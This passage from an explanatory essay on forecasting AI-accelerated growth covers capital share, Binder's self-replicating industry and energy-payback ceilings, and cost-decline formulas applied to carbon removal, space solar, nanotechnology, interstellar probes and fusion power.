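| Computers receive a growing share of income | About 4.3% in 2000, 3.0% in the latest figures | No |

If capital's share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would take about 150 years to reach 100%. The figures on computers come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the recent investment in AI data centres, which could raise the share again.

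Failing these tests is weaker evidence against a singularity than it appears. In Jones and Tonetti's central case for fast-improving machines, capital's share stays near 37% even though growth explodes. Cheaper machines push the share down while automation of new tasks pushes it up, and the two effects roughly cancel, so an economist waiting for capital's share to rise would get no warning. Productivity growth is a better indicator, but it would rise only once the acceleration had begun.

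### How fast factories could reproduce themselves

Once machines can do all the work, the bottleneck shifts from human labour to physical production. Robots could then build factories that make more robots and more factories. This self-reinforcing growth of physical production is called an industrial explosion.

Damon Binder (2026) has calculated how fast it could go with today's production techniques. The method uses input-output tables, government statistics that record what each industry buys from every other industry. For an economy that makes a single good and reinvests everything, the calculation is simple:

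maximum growth rate = (output − materials used − equipment worn out) ÷ capital

Suppose capital worth $100 produces $90 of goods a year, of which $25 goes on materials and $5 on replacing worn-out equipment. The remaining $60 is new capital, so the economy can grow 60% a year.

Binder applies the same idea to 398 American industries. The full calculation finds the mix of industries in which they can all grow at the same rate, each making exactly what the others need. Economists call this rate the von Neumann growth rate.

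Machines also have to replace the workers. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot's body costs $30,000. If the robot worked almost without a break and its work was worth $30 an hour, it would produce about $260,000 of value a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Computing adds little to the cost if the central assumption about how much is needed to match a human brain is right, but that assumption could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

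In the next table, "emergency use" means running factories at the level they could sustain in a national emergency. The rows with delays assume that equipment takes an average of one month to enter service and buildings six months, and that mining needs twice as much capital as today.

| Assumptions | Growth over a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency use, no delays | 120% | 11 months |
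| Emergency use, with delays and costlier mining | 80% | 14 months |
| Factories running every hour of the week, with delays and costlier mining | 160% | 9 months |
| Emergency use, with delays, costlier mining and consumption | 38% | 26 months |
| Factories running every hour, with delays, costlier mining and consumption | 77% | 15 months |

The economy could double in just over two years even if robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories ran no harder than they do now. This estimate does not allow for delays, depletion or consumption. Data for other rich countries give similar results.

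This calculation treats bottlenecks more strictly than Jones and Tonetti's model does. The tables fix how much steel, electricity and machinery each product needs, so extra steel cannot make up for missing electricity. Growth is still fast because the economy can produce more of every input. A weak link therefore limits growth only if its supply grows slowly, as the supply of human workers does.

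The first doubling would take longer than later ones because today's economy has far more services and consumer goods, and far less mining and heavy industry, than the mix that would grow fastest. Binder finds that shifting to that mix would take several years. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one or two years.

Semiconductors could slow growth further. Advanced chips depend on long supply chains and specialised machines, and a shortage of one such machine may not show up in an industry average. Binder doubts that chips would be the main limit, since they make up a small part of the capital an expanding economy needs, but has not studied the question in detail. An input that accounts for a small share of costs can still limit growth if nothing can replace it.

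### Energy payback time

Every new power station takes energy to build. Its energy payback time is how long it has to run to produce that much energy. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. The energy supply cannot grow faster than this allows, even if everything else is free:

maximum growth rate = 1 ÷ payback time

The shortest possible doubling time is therefore about 0.69 times the payback time. Binder calculates that today's utility-scale solar farms have a payback time of about 1.6 years, counting the whole supply chain. A solar-powered economy could then double no faster than once every 13 months. The doubling time in Hanson's model where technology improves with experience is also 13 months, so growth at the model's rate would use all the energy such a system could produce.

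Fossil fuels recoup the investment in them faster than solar power does, but supplies are limited. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large as today's would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. If the calculation leaves out the buildings and equipment that serve only human workers, the whole economy could double in about 7 months with today's energy mix and 17 months on solar electricity. If energy were free, machine tools, steel and other capital goods would become the limit, and growth would be only about a third faster than with today's mix.

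Better technology could relax the energy limit. Binder describes a solar power system with thin, light panels that last only one year. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system could take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. When factories and delays are included, versions of the system could double in roughly ten days to a month.

The design needs abundant robot labour and solar cells that no one yet makes at scale. It would also use more than today's known reserves of iodine and caesium by the time it reached about five times current world power. It covers only energy, so robots and chips might still take much longer to reproduce. But it does suggest that today's payback times reflect current engineering and that better technology could greatly shorten them.

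### Why possible growth may not happen

Binder's figures are ceilings for an economy that has already automated all work. They include no estimate of whether or when that will happen. Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation fits this description, since people in it keep doing essential tasks for many decades.

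Full automation would not guarantee growth at the maximum rate. Someone would still have to finance the factories, find land for them and get permission to build. Voters may object to mines and power lines, and governments may restrict robots or tax the income they produce. People may also prefer to consume more and reinvest less. Competition between countries, however, encourages investment. If two equally large economies were both capable of the maximum rate, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large as the second after two years. A country that feared a rival might therefore invest more than its citizens wanted.

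A forecaster should estimate these probabilities separately. For example, someone who sees a 20% chance of full automation by 2040, and a 50% chance of rapid industrial expansion if that happens, should give the two together a 10% chance. Treating the yearly doubling as the central forecast would skip both estimates. The ceilings assume no further improvement in technology, so growth could exceed them if automated research made production more efficient.

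### Symptoms of a missing bottleneck

A projection has probably left out a bottleneck if it has any of these features:

- **One cheap input makes output grow without limit.** The model probably sets the elasticity of substitution at 1 or higher.
- **Computing keeps a constant share of income as its price collapses.** Hanson's formula assumes this, but the American share has fallen since 2000.
- **Human tasks disappear at an unexplained speed.** Growth of 30% a year needs machines to take over roughly a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year.
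- **Saved research time turns directly into discoveries.** Laboratories and field trials also have to expand.
- **New factories start work the moment someone pays for them.** At a doubling time of one year, a two-year construction project misses two doublings.
- **The economy doubles in less than 0.69 times its energy payback time.** The projection then needs a better energy source, and the modeller should say which one.
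- **Growth in the first year is already far above the real figure.** The model may treat a limit that exists today as if it had already gone.

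## From a growth rate to a particular technology

A growth projection can pass all these checks and still not show which inventions an economy will have. World output could grow tenfold without anyone building a fusion power station or a space elevator. To estimate when a particular technology will arrive, a forecaster has to find out what is holding it back and whether faster improvement would help.

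### What GDP growth leaves out

Real GDP growth is an average of the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by the good's share of spending. A product that accounts for 0.1% of spending adds only 0.1 percentage points to growth in a year when its output doubles, and one that nobody can buy yet adds nothing. Many different sets of inventions can therefore produce the same growth rate. For example, the steady growth of American output per person does not show when electricity or computers arrived.

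New goods can even slow measured growth. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) describes an economy that produces only food, whose output grows 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows 1% a year. People are better off because they have as much food as before and music as well. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

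In another of Trammell's examples, one good after another becomes free in unlimited quantities, yet GDP grows at a constant rate because people keep shifting their spending to newer, scarcer goods. Valuing everything at old prices would not solve the problem. If the oceans turned into orange juice, GDP at last year's prices would rise enormously, but few people would be much better off.

Trammell accepts that GDP is a good guide to prosperity when comparing countries today, or one country over time, but it is a poor guide when comparing possible futures with different inventions. Trammell thinks full automation is likely, but gives only about even odds that GDP growth will ever exceed ten times its present rate. We therefore could not conclude from slow growth that technology had stood still, or from fast growth that any particular machine existed.

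### Sorting technologies by what blocks them

Four kinds of barrier can keep a technology out of use, and faster improvement affects each one differently.

| Barrier | How to recognise it | Example | Effect of faster improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical law | No design can get past the limit | Travelling faster than light | None |
| Missing knowledge or materials | Physics allows it, but nobody knows how to make some essential part | The cable for a space elevator | Direct, because research may find the answer sooner |
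| Cost | It works, but too few buyers can afford it | Solar power in 1976 | Direct, because costs fall or incomes rise faster |
| Testing and permission | It works and buyers would pay, but they have to wait | A new drug in human trials | Mostly indirect |

Better simulations might reduce the number of drug trials that fail, but they cannot make a five-year trial finish in one year. Permission can also take longer than construction. *24/7 renewables* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, says that developers can typically build a solar or wind farm with batteries in one to two years once they have permits and a grid connection. In many countries, getting the permits and connection makes the whole project take much longer. Governments can shorten such delays by changing the rules, which a higher rate of TFP growth does not do.

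Many technologies face several barriers in turn. Suppose a technology needs 12 years of research, 23 years of falling costs and 10 years of testing, for a total of 45 years. If AI makes the research and the cost reductions ten times as fast, the total falls to 13.5 years. The technology arrives only 3.3 times as fast because testing still takes 10 years, which is now about three quarters of the wait.

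### Closing a cost gap

For a technology that already works but costs too much, a simple formula estimates the wait:

years = ln(current cost ÷ affordable cost) ÷ annual rate of decline

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the results for three gaps.

| Current cost, compared with the affordable cost | Costs fall 2% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 35 years | 7 years | 3.5 years |
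| 10 times | 115 years | 23 years | 12 years |
| 100 times | 230 years | 46 years | 23 years |

The rates are continuous. A price that instead drops by 20% once a year closes a tenfold gap in a little over ten years rather than twelve.

A hundredfold gap takes only twice as long to close as a tenfold gap, but halving the rate of decline also doubles the wait. The rate therefore deserves more care than the size of the gap, and it varies widely between technologies. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Solar power, wind power and batteries have become about 10% cheaper a year for several decades, and transistors and optical fibres have improved by as much as 40–50% a year. Nuclear power has become more expensive, and the formula gives no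 date for a technology whose cost isn't falling.

Experts can also badly underestimate the rate. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was as high as 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year. Closing a tenfold gap would take 89 years at 2.6% a year, but only 15 years at 15%.

Faster TFP growth does not necessarily make a technology's inflation-adjusted cost fall faster. If every industry improves equally fast, inflation-adjusted prices stay the same because no product becomes cheaper relative to the others. The technology then becomes affordable because incomes rise. If TFP growth doubles and income growth rises from 1.5% to 3% a year, buyers who spend a constant share of their income on the technology close a tenfold gap between its price and their budget in 77 years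 instead of 154. If its cost also falls, the gap closes at the sum of the income growth rate and the rate of cost decline.

### Experience rates

The formula treats cost as falling with time, but it may fall with production instead. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed this pattern in aircraft manufacturing. The usual equation, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) sets out, is

cost = starting cost × (cumulative production ÷ starting cumulative production)^(−α)

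Cumulative production is the number of units ever made, and α measures how strongly cost responds to it. The experience rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, and it equals 1 − 2^(−α).

The next table shows what it takes to make a technology ten times cheaper.

| Experience rate | Doublings needed | Increase in cumulative production | Years, if cumulative production grows 20% a year | Years, if it grows 40% a year |
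|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.9 | 3.8 million-fold | 83 | 45 |
| 20% | 10.3 | 1,300-fold | 39 | 21 |
| 30% | 6.5 | 88-fold | 25 | 13 |

Solar panels have one of the best records. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, their price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. These figures imply an experience rate of about 27%.

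Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested experience-curve forecasts on 51 products and technologies. They repeatedly used a few years of past data to forecast later costs that were already known. The forecasts were reasonably accurate, but usually no better than assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. For most products, cumulative production grows at a steady rate, so the two methods give nearly the same forecast.

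Forecasts based on production and forecasts based on time would differ if AI suddenly made production grow much faster. Suppose a technology has been getting 10% cheaper a year, and the growth rate of its cumulative production then doubles. If cost depends only on cumulative production, it will now fall about 20% a year, but if cost depends only on time, it will still fall 10%. The tests also assumed that the forecaster knew how much producers would make, which someone forecasting an AI boom would have to predict too.

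The Second World War helps separate the effect of production experience from that of general progress over time, because governments ordered weapons for military reasons, not because they had become cheap. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, found that the two contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If the same split applied to the technology in the example, its cost would fall 15% a year, and a tenfold gap would close in about 15 years.

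Experience also costs money, because somebody has to buy the early units while they are still too expensive. If a technology has an experience rate of 20% and a price ten times too high, and replacing all the units made so far would cost $1 billion at today's price, buyers would have to spend about $187 billion before the price became affordable. About $59 billion of that would be the excess over the affordable price, which governments or patient investors would have to cover. They could raise this money more easily in a faster-growing economy, but they would still have to choose to spend it.

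### Rivals get cheaper too

Often the affordable cost is the price of whatever already does the job. That price may also be falling, so only the difference between the two rates closes the gap:

years = ln(current cost ÷ rival's cost) ÷ (rate of decline − rival's rate of decline)

If AI speeds up cost declines by the same factor for every technology, it changes how soon a new technology catches up with its rival, but not whether it does. If a new source of electricity costs ten times as much as its rival, and its cost falls 10% a year while the rival's falls 4%, it catches up in 38 years. If AI doubles both rates, it catches up in 19. But if the rates are swapped, so that the rival's cost falls 10% a year and the new source's falls 4%, the new source never catches up, and doubling both rates makes it fall behind faster.

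AI could change which technology wins if it speeds up research on some technologies more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that research will speed up least where experiments are slow or expensive. If so, a technology whose remaining problems can be solved on a computer would gain on a rival that needs a new test plant for every improvement. A forecaster who expects AI to make an expensive technology competitive should therefore explain why AI would help that technology more than its competitors.

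### Epoch AI's proposal

Sorting and cost formulas work best for technologies that already exist in some form. For more distant ones, Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), published in July, proposes a method with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State the assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, how much computing power each one needs, and what robots they control.
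3. Estimate how long these workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Epoch AI argues that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but rarely about how difficult particular inventions would be. The proposal builds on exploratory engineering, in which someone works out a plausible design for a future technology long before anyone can build it. It adds explicit assumptions about AI, which other people can vary. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, Binder's calculation of how fast robots could expand solar power.

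Exploratory engineering has had some successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of a rocket and used it to show that liquid fuels could provide enough speed for space travel, but gunpowder could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio, television and telephone signals through three satellites that would stay above fixed points on the equator, about 19 years before satellites did this reliably.

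Epoch AI admits that it selected these examples to support its argument, and that a list of all the failed attempts might look much worse. Two successes can't establish how often the method works. Both calculations were right about what was possible, but neither predicted when it would happen.

Another objection is that nobody can model a mind much cleverer than a human. Epoch AI suggests starting with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AI systems that match top human experts. If they could develop a technology within a few years, a billion cleverer systems could too. Cleverer systems might also succeed where these failed, but a negative result would still show which extra abilities a more optimistic forecast depends on.

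### Carbon removal from air

Removing carbon dioxide from ordinary air is mainly a cost problem. The gas makes up only about 0.04% of the air, but the thermodynamic minimum energy needed to separate out a tonne of it is only about 120 kilowatt-hours. TaiyangNews' *IRENA* gives the average cost of electricity from new solar farms in 2025 as $44 per megawatt-hour, so that energy would cost about $5. Real machines need many times more energy and are themselves expensive.

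The most useful figure for the formula is the rate at which the cost falls. The nearest long record, for carbon capture and storage, is discouraging. This technology usually takes carbon dioxide from factories or power stations, where the gas is far more concentrated than in the open air. Oil companies have used it commercially for 50 years, pumping the gas underground to force out more oil. Way and colleagues report that its cost has not fallen in that time, and at that rate a cost gap would never close.

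Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air might do better if factories could mass-produce them like solar panels. But manufacturers need sales to gain experience, and few people will pay to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide unless a government rewards or requires it. Removal also has to compete with ways of avoiding emissions, such as solar power, wind power and batteries, which have all been getting cheaper. Faster growth would help most by making societies rich enough to pay for removal, but we can't predict from past costs when that will happen.

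### Space-based solar power

A space-based solar plant would collect sunlight in orbit and beam the energy to the ground as microwaves. The main barrier is cost, although technical problems also remain. In a study for the British government, *Feasibility of Small-Scale Space Based Solar Power (SBSP) Systems*, Baxter, Ward and White (2026) estimate that the first small system would produce electricity for £335–595 per megawatt-hour in 2030. They expect this to fall to £87–129 by 2040, a decline of nearly 15% a year.

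Part of that decline comes from cheaper finance. According to pv magazine's *Space-based solar could be competitive by 2040, UK government finds* (2026), the study assumes that the return investors demand will drop from 20% to 9.1% as the technology becomes proven. This drop, which can happen only once, would by itself cut the annual cost of repaying investors by about 42% if the satellites last 15 years. That is more than a third of the projected decline in proportional terms.

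Launch costs are the largest source of uncertainty, and the study relies on SpaceX's Starship to bring them down. But cheaper launches would not be enough. NASA's *Space-Based Solar Power* (2024) estimates that one design would produce electricity for $0.60 per kilowatt-hour, or $600 per megawatt-hour. Cutting launch prices by 90% would lower this only to $0.20. To make the design competitive, NASA also had to assume longer-lasting satellites, cheaper servicing, electric engines to reach the final orbit, and efficient mass production. Together these changes cut the total cost by 95%, which would take 30 years at 10% a year.

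Critics consider NASA's starting assumptions too pessimistic. Freethink's *NASA lays out the path to space-based solar power* notes that the report assumes a launch cost of $1,000 per kilogram, while SpaceX hopes to reach $200.

The main difficulty for space solar is competition from power generated on the ground. Dardour and colleagues calculate that in 2025, wind farms with batteries could meet 95% of a constant demand in Brazil, Germany and Australia at a cost of $88–94 per megawatt-hour. They project that this cost will fall to $67 or less by 2035, and at the same pace it would reach about $57 by 2040. The British estimate for space solar in 2040 is $118–175 at pv magazine's exchange rate, and the middle of that range is about 2.6 times the $57 for wind.

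If both trends continued after 2040, space solar would catch up in eight or nine years, or about sixteen without the one-time gain from cheaper finance. It would be further behind in sunny regions, because Dardour and colleagues expect solar farms with batteries to supply steady power for less than $50 at the best sites by 2035. The first customers for space solar may be in places such as polar research stations, where Baxter and colleagues think it could already cost less than other sources. Faster improvement would bring space solar closer to being competitive, but it would also make batteries cheaper.

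### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology would use tiny machines to build products by putting molecules in exact positions. Living cells already assemble proteins from smaller molecules, so physics allows at least one version of the idea, but nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind because nobody knows how. Cumulative production is therefore zero, so there is no price to put into the cost formula and no experience rate to measure.

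Epoch AI quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who argues that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably invent technologies like this within a year or two. The claim could be right, but it assumes that a shortage of skilled researchers is the main obstacle. The work could go very quickly if AI systems can test most designs in simulation, but it would be limited by the speed of laboratory work if they have to build each design and find out why it fails.

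Making a century of progress in a decade would bring nanotechnology within ten years if it is a century away at today's pace, but not if it is five centuries away. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how far away it is. Faster research would directly help its development, but the growth models cannot predict when it would arrive.

### Self-replicating interstellar probes

A self-replicating probe would travel to another star, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them towards further stars. No one yet knows how to build one, and physical law limits how fast it could travel. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, a distance the Voyager 1 spacecraft would need about 75,000 years to cover.

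A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take about eight and a half years, but reaching that speed takes at least 3.9 billion kilowatt-hours per kilogram. At $44 per megawatt-hour, the energy alone would cost about $170 million per kilogram, even if the launch system wasted none of it. The probe would also have to slow down when it arrived.

A much larger economy could afford that cost. Epoch AI describes a study in which Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a 1980s probe design with a method for taking planets apart for materials and energy. They argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to settle the entire reachable universe.

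Faster improvement could therefore make the launch happen much sooner, but it would hardly shorten the journey. The first full test, sending a probe to the nearest star at half the speed of light, would take almost 13 years, including the 4.2 years for its signal to return. Crossing the galaxy would take at least 100,000 years, no matter how good the design.

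## Fusion power

Fusion power faces several of these barriers. Fusion is physically possible, since it powers the Sun, but engineers still lack some of the knowledge and materials needed to build a power station, and the first stations would probably produce expensive electricity. Faster research would help with some of these problems much more than others.

### What a reactor has to achieve

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases energy. Most projects plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because they fuse most easily. Nuclei repel one another, so the fuel has to be extremely hot. At such temperatures it becomes plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei.

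Whether the plasma can keep itself hot depends on its temperature (T), its density (n) and its energy confinement time (τ), which measures how slowly heat leaks out. Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Too cheap to meter?*, give the threshold for deuterium and tritium as

T × n × τ ≥ 6 × 10^21 keV·s/m³

Physicists measure plasma temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 12 million °C.

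The two main approaches reach the threshold at very different densities. A tokamak uses magnets to hold a thin plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber. At 15 keV and 10^20 particles per cubic metre, roughly 250,000 times thinner than air, the plasma has to hold its heat for four seconds. Laser fusion crushes a small fuel pellet to a much higher density. At the same temperature and 10^31 particles per cubic metre, the plasma has to hold its heat for only 40 trillionths of a second.

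A high temperature alone therefore proves little. In October 2026 the Canadian company General Fusion announced a "world first" after heating plasma past 1 keV, according to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026). 1 keV is a fifteenth of the temperature in the example.

### Energy gain and net electricity

The usual measure of success is Q, the fusion energy released divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. Q above 1 is a scientific milestone, but a power station needs a much higher Q.

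Suppose a tokamak heats its plasma with 100 megawatts (MW) and reaches a Q of 10. Fusion releases 1,000 MW, which together with the heating power gives about 1,100 MW of heat. A turbine with 40% efficiency turns this into 440 MW of electricity. If the heating equipment is 50% efficient, it uses 200 MW of that, which leaves 240 MW for pumps, cooling and customers. At a Q of 4, the turbine would produce only 200 MW, and the heating equipment would use all of it.

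The difference is far larger for lasers. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California is the only machine that has exceeded a Q of 1. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs it, reports that on 7 April 2025 its lasers delivered 2.08 megajoules to a target that released 8.6, a gain of 4.13. The Belfer Center calculates that the energy released would make 5 megajoules of electricity at best, about an eightieth of what the shot consumed. Böhnlein and colleagues write that a laser power plant would need about 100 megajoules from each shot and 10 to 20 shots a second.

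The National Academies' *Bringing Fusion to the U.S. Grid* (2021) requires a pilot plant to produce at least 50 MW more electricity than it consumes. Meeting that requirement would not be enough to make fusion commercially viable. Banks (2026), in *Researchers propose 'economic Q' metric for judging fusion power plant viability*, describes a proposed measure that uses ten parameters to judge whether a plant could cover its costs.

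### Where the leading machines stand

NIF's record still stood in March 2026. By then, damage to its optics had forced a temporary limit on laser energy, as Brunton (2026) told NIF users in *National Ignition Facility Update*. In April, the US government approved an upgrade to increase NIF's laser energy, mainly for nuclear weapons research, according to the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

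ITER, a large tokamak that a group of countries is building in France, is meant to produce 500 MW of fusion power at a Q of 5–10 in runs of a few minutes. Physics Today reported that it would start in 2034 and begin using tritium fuel perhaps a few years later.

SPARC, a smaller tokamak in Massachusetts, should produce results much sooner. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) designed it around new superconducting magnets, whose stronger fields allow a more compact machine. Shankland (2026) writes in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's blog, that the design aims for a Q above 10, which leaves a good margin for reaching 1. By August CFS had tested 13 of the 18 main magnets and found them nearly identical.

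CFS expects to finish building SPARC in early to mid 2027, according to Fusion Energy Base, which put it at roughly 80% complete in July 2026. ENR had put it at about 65% in August 2025, when the company raised $863 million. At that pace SPARC would be finished around September 2027, although such percentages are rough. The company's first power plant, ARC, would deliver 400 MW of net electricity in Virginia in the early 2030s.

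Other companies promise even earlier dates. Helion says it will supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, and Pacific Fusion has begun building a test facility in New Mexico, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Helion's test machine reached 150 million °C in February 2026, as Live in the Future reports, but no company has shown that it can produce net electricity. In *Nuclear fusion research shifts focus*, Dering, Wimmers and colleagues (2026) still consider energy applications highly unlikely.

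### Which problems more intelligence could solve

Smarter machines could improve plasma control the most, because much of it is a computing problem. A tokamak's plasma can become unstable within milliseconds, and operators have to adjust many magnets and heating systems together.

Fortune reported in February 2022 that an AI system from DeepMind had helped control a fusion plasma. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center had trained a neural network by trial and error in a simulator, rewarding it for holding the plasma in a chosen shape. They then connected it to a real tokamak in Lausanne, where it controlled 19 magnetic coils. The team produced several plasma shapes, training a new network for each, and briefly held two separate plasmas in the chamber.

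In 2024 a team led from Princeton used two neural networks to try to prevent a type of plasma instability called tearing in DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The first network, trained on past experiments, predicted tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead. The second adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape to keep the predicted risk low, and the plasma stayed stable in tests. Both experiments improved control of existing machines, but neither produced net energy or tested the conditions inside a power plant.

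CFS has also built a digital twin (a detailed computer copy) of SPARC with Siemens and Nvidia. *Fusion power nearly ready for prime time as Commonwealth builds first pilot* (Blum, 2026) describes the twin's unveiling in January. The twin's value will depend on how well it matches SPARC once the real machine runs.

Theory needs the same kind of check. In 1982 researchers in Germany found by experiment that a plasma suddenly holds its heat much better once heating passes a threshold. *Fusion's 40-year heat puzzle faces a test in Massachusetts* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that a Swiss team offered an explanation in November 2026 and estimated how much heating ITER and SPARC will need. More intelligence might have shortened the wait of more than forty years, but the explanation still has to be tested in SPARC.

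**Materials** research depends more on experiments. Fusion neutrons damage the reactor's structure. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fusion Power* gives their energy as 14.1 million electronvolts, compared with about 2 million for neutrons from fission. AI could propose and simulate better alloys, but to find out whether a wall lasts five years, engineers have to expose samples to five years' worth of fusion neutrons. Doing this faster requires building a more intense neutron source.

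Commercial Fusion, an industry newsletter, argues that short-lived walls are acceptable in pilot plants but not in plants that run around the clock. Replacing walls also stops production. At the plant costs Böhnlein and colleagues assume, electricity would cost nearly 50% more if a plant ran 50% of the time instead of 75%.

**Tritium** is scarce because it barely occurs in nature and half of any stock decays in about 12 years. A reactor with 1,000 MW of fusion power burns about 56 kilograms of it a year. Each reaction releases one neutron, which can make a new tritium nucleus if it hits lithium in a blanket around the plasma. Some neutrons miss, so the blanket also needs a material that multiplies them.

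Simulations can compare blanket designs, but nobody has yet run a blanket around a working power reactor. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) will test its own blanket at a British facility, according to its *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026). Tritium supply could also limit how fast the industry grows. A blanket that made 5% more tritium than the reactor burned would leave less than three kilograms a year for starting new plants.

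The last problem is **plant cost**. AI could search for designs with fewer parts, simpler magnets or easier maintenance, and robots might eventually build them more cheaply. But no one knows a new design's real cost until a plant is built, and Böhnlein and colleagues assume that building a first plant takes eight years. If designing it took another four years, making the design work ten times as fast would only cut the total from 12 years to 8.4.

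### What the electricity would cost

Böhnlein and colleagues collected 56 studies of fusion costs, published between 1975 and 2024, and ran 10,000 simulations with values drawn from the range in those studies. In 2018 dollars, the median cost is $206.7 per megawatt-hour for a first magnetic-fusion plant and $114.6 for the tenth. American consumer prices rose about 28% from 2018 to 2025, so these costs are roughly $265 and $147 in 2025 dollars.

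| Source of electricity | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| New solar farms, 2025 average | $44 |
| Wind with batteries, meeting 95% of a constant demand, 2025 | $88–94 |
| The same, projected for 2035 | $67 or less |
| Solar with batteries at the best sites, projected for 2035 | under $50 |
| Tenth fusion plant | $147 |
| First fusion plant | $265 |

The solar and wind figures come from the International Renewable Energy Agency work used above for space-based solar power. For fission, Böhnlein and colleagues say only that projected fusion costs are in the range of today's light-water reactors, which they consider too expensive to compete with renewables and batteries.

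Building and financing the plant account for nearly nine tenths of the first-plant cost, so reducing the return that investors require from 7% to 5% or 3% lowers the estimates by 19–38%, depending on the type of plant. But the estimates leave out the costs of waste, decommissioning and replacement parts, and every input is hypothetical because no such plant exists.

CFS expects ARC to cost billions of dollars rather than tens of billions, according to Fusion Energy Base. By the same calculation as before, with 400 MW of output, ARC's electricity would cost about $230 per megawatt-hour if the plant cost $5 billion to build, $110 at $2 billion and $70 at $1 billion. Only the $1 billion plant's electricity would come close to the cost of wind with batteries in 2035.

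### How fast the cost might fall

The studies that Böhnlein and colleagues reviewed imply that construction costs fall by an average of 19.5% each time the number of magnetic-fusion plants doubles. Tang and colleagues, at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, think this is far too optimistic. They compared fusion plants with technologies whose experience rates are known. Products that are large, complex and partly customised tend to get cheaper slowly, and fusion plants are all three. Tang and colleagues conclude that 2–8% is realistic, compared with the 8–20% that most projections assume. (Böhnlein and colleagues mistakenly cite 8–20% as the range that Tang's team considers feasible.)

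The estimate is inferred from other technologies, and experts badly underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper. Fission is a closer comparison to fusion than solar is, because solar panels are small, nearly identical and made in factories by the million. Fission's historical experience rates range from 2% to 15%, and its costs have risen in some countries.

As the table shows, the experience rate greatly affects how many plants the industry would have to build before fusion's cost fell from $265 to $67, the projected cost of wind with batteries in 2035.

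| Experience rate | Doublings needed | Plants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 68 | more than 10^20 |
| 5% | 27 | 117 million |
| 8% | 16.5 | 92,000 |
| 20% | 6.2 | 72 |

If each plant had 1,000 MW of capacity, 92,000 of them would produce about twenty times as much electricity as the world now uses. So building more plants cannot realistically close the gap at 8% or less.

A cheaper starting design would help much more. If AI halved the cost of the first plant, the number of plants needed at an experience rate of 8% would fall from 92,000 to about 290. Tang and colleagues urge researchers to look for designs whose costs could fall faster. Pacific Fusion says it is designing modular plants for mass production. These might have a higher experience rate, but the company has not built one.

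### When fusion would become competitive

To turn these rates into dates, suppose the first plant opens in 2035 and the cumulative number of plants then grows 20% a year. The cost of wind with batteries falls about 3% a year in the projection to 2035. The cost gap between fusion and wind with batteries closes at the difference between the rates at which their costs fall. The last two columns show what happens if AI doubles the rate at which costs fall.

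| Experience rate | Fall in fusion's cost, a year | Wait if the rival stays at $67 | Wait if the rival keeps getting cheaper | Wait if both rates double | Wait if only fusion's rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 102 years | never | never | never |
| 8% | 2.2% | 63 years | never | never | 104 years |
| 20% | 5.7% | 23 years | 49 years | 24 years | 16 years |

With the optimistic 20%, fusion catches up in 2084 at ordinary rates of improvement and in 2059 if AI speeds up both technologies equally. With 8%, fusion falls further behind in both cases. The 63-year and 104-year figures are also too optimistic, because 20% annual growth for that long would require an impossible number of plants.

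The row for 8% includes the case where fusion works but nobody chooses it. If both rates double, fusion electricity costs about $88 per megawatt-hour by 2060, which is what wind with batteries costs today. But wind with batteries then costs about $15, so fusion has gone from four times as expensive to six times as expensive.

The rival probably could not keep getting cheaper at that pace for so long, because towers, land and power lines would still cost something. If the rival's cost stopped falling at $40, fusion would catch up around 2078, provided that fusion's cost kept falling because of research rather than the number of plants.

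### Where fusion could still win

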